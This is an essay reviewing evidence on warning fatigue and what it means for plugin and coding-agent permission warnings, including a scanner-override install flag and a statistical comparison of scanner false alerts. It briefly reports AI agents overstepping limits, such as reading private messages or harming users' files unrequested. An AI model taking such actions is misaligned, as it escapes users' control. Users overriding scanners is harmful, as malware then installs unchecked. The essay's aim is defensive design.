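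The 2018 paper also includes a field experiment, because a weaker brain response doesn't prove that anyone behaves less safely. The experiment's task is the closest in this research to installing a plugin. The researchers built an Android app store, and 102 students used it on their own phones for three weeks. Each weekday the students had to install and rank three apps. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app whose list included one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card. Every student passed a quiz on the four permissions and knew they could lose course credit for choosing too many risky apps.

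At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected only 55%, while those who saw warnings with changing colours, symbols and animations rejected 76%.

The students knew the rule, so ignorance can't explain the decline. They may have stopped reading, and they may also have noticed that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. Plugin users could easily learn the same lesson, since a stolen password often causes no visible trouble on the day of installation.

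The students saw nearly five warnings a day, and few people install plugins that often. The students were also more likely to reject a risky app after a break of a day or more from the warnings. But people may tire of warnings in general, not just of one particular warning. In an earlier laboratory study that Vance and colleagues review, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than half of those who ignored it later blamed their daily exposure to warnings of all kinds.

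### What browser users did with 25 million warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people respond to browser warnings on their own computers. It used statistics from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share them, covering 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the website.

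| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of the warnings in five of the six groups. By contrast, earlier laboratory studies found click-through rates of 55% to 80% for a similar Firefox SSL warning. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate how often people ignore warnings.

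The most relevant finding for plugins is that people clicked through SSL warnings much more often than malware warnings, which were more reliable. Both browsers based their malware warnings on Google's list of malicious sites, which was almost never wrong. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't verify a site's identity, and the usual reason may be only a mistake by the site's owner.

This fits alert fatigue but doesn't prove it, because the two browsers' warnings looked different, and Firefox saved a user's exceptions while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. A comparison within Chrome avoids some of these problems. Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about the most common SSL error but 57% of those about expired certificates, which were less common. They also dismissed the common warning faster.

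Plugin scanners make many more mistakes than Google's list did, so users probably click through plugin warnings at a rate closer to Chrome's 70% than to Firefox's 7%. Technical skill may not make users more likely to heed warnings. Users of Chrome's experimental nightly version, who are presumably more technical than most, clicked through 55% of malware warnings.

*Your Reputation Precedes You*, a follow-up study by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, found that Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings, close to the earlier figure. A site's reputation and the user's browsing history both affected whether the user clicked through. If reputation has the same effect on plugins, users will be especially likely to dismiss a warning about an official package.

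### What agent users approve

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. These prompts appear far more often than install warnings, and researchers have begun to count users' answers.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests.

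Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may reflect differences between testers, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

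Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. The rate on people's own machines may be higher than 13.6%. But many real users don't review commands at all. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

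People describe their own habits a little more favorably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default.

Knowing about the risks of agents doesn't seem to make users much more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve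 more requests. A platform shouldn't expect publicising malicious plugins to make users more careful.

Reviewers of AI-written code show a similar drift. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared each reviewer's early and late decisions on code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall.

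### What happens when nobody has to approve

Some users who turn prompts off let the agent do anything, while others use an automatic check that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and 80 involved actions that the user had set the agent to approve automatically. Another common problem was a prompt that showed a command without explaining its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code. The reports describe things that went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval is safe.

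Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than its testers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, though, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the work they were doing.

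### The missing evidence on plugin installation

None of these studies measured how many people cancel installing an agent plugin after seeing a warning. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which analyses what published skills can do, suggests showing users a profile of a skill's capabilities when they install it, but adds that somebody still needs to test whether this improves decisions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) advises users to review permissions before installing a skill, but nobody seems to have tested how many people do this or whether it protects them.

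Users might heed plugin warnings more or less often than permission prompts. People install plugins less often than they answer permission prompts, so each warning should seem less familiar. But someone who has searched for a calendar plugin and typed the install command has already decided that they want it. The warning then has to change their mind, which may be harder than informing a choice they haven't made yet.

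A platform could find out whether users heed plugin warnings by counting what they do after seeing one, as the browser makers did. ClawHub's "Review" result would make a good test, because OpenClaw shows it to the user and then continues with the installation. If people remove plugins marked "Review" no more often than plugins marked "Safe", the notice isn't protecting them. The count would need usage data, which some OpenClaw users may not want to share.

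### How false alerts outnumber true ones

Without that evidence, arithmetic can at least show how informative a warning is to someone who reads it. Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 plugin installations are of official packages and 4,000 are of third-party packages. Forty of the installations are malicious, all third-party. The scanner catches 90% of malicious packages and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

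The scanner flags 36 of the 40 malicious installs and 996 of the 9,960 harmless ones, so 3.5% of its 1,032 alerts are true. If the platform exempts official packages, that removes 600 false alerts and no true ones, and 8.3% of the remaining 432 alerts are true.

Official packages are not always safe, as the malicious releases of Microsoft's durabletask package show. The example left out this risk, which made the exemption appear to have no downside. Suppose that ten of the 6,000 official installs are compromised.

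| Official packages | Rule | Alerts | True alerts | Share true | Malicious installs without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless | scan everything | 1,032 | 36 | 3.5% | 4 |
| All harmless | exempt official packages | 432 | 36 | 8.3% | 4 |
| Ten compromised | scan everything | 1,040 | 45 | 4.3% | 5 |
| Ten compromised | exempt official packages | 432 | 36 | 8.3% | 14 |

Under the exemption, users see no warning for any of the ten compromised installs, nine of which the scanner would have flagged. To show those nine alerts, the platform would also have to show 599 false ones.

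Whether the exemption is worthwhile depends on how users respond to alerts. Scanning everything flags 45 malicious installs, so if users cancel 40% of those, it stops 18. The exemption leaves only 36 flagged, so users would have to cancel over half of them for it to stop more. Nobody knows whether seeing fewer false alerts would make users that attentive. Even with the exemption, 11 out of 12 alerts are false, so a user could easily dismiss dozens before seeing a true one.

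Real errors would also be less evenly spread, because everyone who installs the same version of a plugin gets the same scan result. This happened with the false warning about the official Discord plugin. The 600 false alerts about official packages might come from only a few popular plugins, whose developers could fix the cause. The ten compromised installs might all be copies of one bad release, in which case the scanner would probably flag all of them or none.

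### Warnings that lost their meaning

The ClawHub set-up guide for PrivateClaw, a third-party OpenClaw plugin, repeatedly told users to install the plugin with `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install` and to keep that option on every manual install path. In the spring, the option overrode OpenClaw's scanner. ClawHub's audit of the guide, *Privateclaw Plugin Setup*, includes a medium-severity finding from SkillSpector because the guide gave this advice without a warning. None of the 65 antivirus engines that checked the guide flagged it, and the audit describes it as a coherent set-up helper.

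The publisher may well have been honest, since the override made the instructions work even when the scanner raised a false alarm. But anyone who copied the command overrode the scanner before it found anything, so the same command would still have installed a later release that contained malware. The option no longer has any effect in OpenClaw, but a guide could likewise tell users to add `--force` or `--accept-capabilities` every time.

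The skill openclaw-reference drew a warning for documenting the same option. It contains only documentation, and ClawHub's *openclaw-reference* describes it as safe to install as a reference. SkillSpector still reported three medium-severity problems, all under "Missing User Warnings", including that the manual mentions the unsafe option without enough caution and that it lists commands to reset or uninstall OpenClaw.

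Those findings are accurate, and an agent that ran the commands by itself could cause trouble. But the warning has the same heading and severity as the one for PrivateClaw, whose guide told people to skip a safety check. A user who has seen the warning on a harmless manual has less reason to stop when it appears on the riskier guide.

Snyk's *claude-plugins-reference-2026* (2026), an audit from March, gives another reference work a "Warn" result because that work describes how Claude Code fetches plugins from public sources, as any complete guide to the subject would have to. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found a similar problem with SkillSpector, which flagged the official install command for SDKMAN, a tool for managing programming software. It flagged the command because somebody could compromise the site it downloads from, which is true of almost any download.

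Severe ratings can be unreliable too. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026), SkillSpector rated eight of 232 benchmark skills "do-not-install", but language models that read those eight agreed that only one raised a real concern. Users who learn that the most severe rating is usually wrong have little reason to heed weaker ones.

### Whether better warnings would help

The browser evidence most strongly supports reducing false alerts, but showing people fewer prompts isn't enough by itself. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions. Another group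 first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for whole categories of action, such as spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions.

The users had mostly chosen "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. They may have felt that the rule had already dealt with the risk. However, Yan's experiment removed questions by category and didn't test the effect of removing false alarms.

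More specific wording may help users reject unsafe requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent asked 80 volunteers to approve actions such as sending a file to an auditor. Sometimes the file contained invoice details that the user had forbidden the agent to share. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, but 24.2% when the screen showed the user's original instruction and stated where the file's contents came from.

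Volunteers took longer to read the better screen (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16) and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (86% instead of 92%). Much of the improvement came from having more facts. A third group saw the same facts as a plain log and approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests. The difference between the log and the better screen is small enough to be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that stating the consequence in one sentence helps.

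A specific warning about a plugin might be that its script sends a Discord token to an address that doesn't belong to Discord. This gives the user something to judge, unlike "suspicious code". The detail should appear in the warning itself, because Chrome users opened the link to an explanation for only 1.6% of the SSL warnings that Akhawe and Felt counted.

Warning design can also push people towards the safe choice without helping them understand the threat. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which graphics promoting the safe option led many more people to choose it, although few understood the threat. Such a design is useful when the warning is almost always right, but with the scanner in the example it would mostly persuade people to give up harmless plugins.

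There is little evidence that typed confirmation makes users heed warnings. OpenClaw asks users to type a plugin's name to accept a policy warning, which prevents them from accepting it with an accidental keypress. But the user may have just typed the same name to install the plugin, and can type it again without reading anything else. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked through malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome's warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one. They suggest that people decide once, and that further clicks don't make them reconsider unless the effort becomes considerable. Asking users to type the address that will receive their data might work better, because they would have to find it in the warning.

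A short enforced delay is also largely untested. Nearly half of the Chrome users who clicked through an SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while those who left took longer to decide. A forced wait might not change anyone's mind, though, since a person can spend it looking at something else. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers decided faster with the consequence screen than with the log, without making more mistakes. The content people read probably matters more than the length of the wait. Still, a test would take little of users' time, since a five-second pause on each of the 432 alerts would total only 36 minutes across all users.

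Having an administrator review alerts moves the decision to someone with more time and knowledge, though it doesn't help home users. At ten minutes each, 432 alerts would take 72 hours to review. If they concern only 60 different packages, and the administrator reviews each package once, the work would take ten hours. Administrators can become habituated too, as the code reviewers apparently did, so sending them fewer false alerts helps.

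### Blocking without a prompt

A platform can avoid habituating users to warnings by not asking them to decide. In 2013, a fifth of Chrome's SSL warnings offered no way to continue. When an ordinary website contained one item from a malicious source, such as an advertisement, Firefox blocked the item and showed the rest of the page without a message. Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, which people who trusted the site may not have believed. Akhawe and Felt suspected that this was why Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings ranged from 11% to 25% in different weeks while Firefox's hardly changed.

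A scanner like the one in the example would block 11 harmless third-party installs for every malicious one, so blocking is hard to justify except for known malware. Publishers would soon write guides to getting around the block, much as PrivateClaw's publisher did. Anthropic's success with automatic blocking doesn't directly apply to plugins, because its check evaluates a specific command in the context of the user's request, while a plugin scanner has to evaluate code before anyone knows what the agent will do with it.

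When a scanner is unsure about a plugin, asking the user is still better than blocking it, provided that users see few such questions and each one explains the problem. Someone who wants a calendar plugin, for example, may know why it contacts an unfamiliar server.

### The case for warning more widely

When a platform suppresses an alert, some users believe that it checked the plugin and found nothing. In *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), a small study of MCP users, 80% of participants thought that platforms should act as security gatekeepers. People who expect this may well take the absence of a warning as approval. Yan's participants also felt strongly in control under every arrangement, even the one where they blocked the fewest unwanted actions, so a user's confidence is a poor sign that the protection works.

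The absence of a warning is most misleading for official packages, because OpenClaw doesn't show their audits to people who install them by id. An experienced user who would have acted on the finding about exposed Discord credentials doesn't see it. A platform can't tell in advance which users are likely to ignore findings, so it can't hide them only from the people they wouldn't help.

This is a good argument for scanning official packages, but it is weaker as a reason to interrupt everyone who installs them. In the example, scanning them adds 608 alerts, of which nine are true, so a user who sees one would be right to assume it is probably false. The package's developers are better able to act on an alert, because they can investigate once for each release and either withdraw the release or correct the scanner. OpenClaw could keep official installs free of prompts and still send every finding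 to the team that maintains the plugin.

It could also print one line saying that it had skipped the audit for this package, with the latest result beside it. Most people would overlook the line. In an early browser study that Akhawe and Felt review, none of the 16 participants looked at the secure connection icon while browsing normally. But anyone who did read the line would have an accurate record, including an administrator checking the installation log after an attack.
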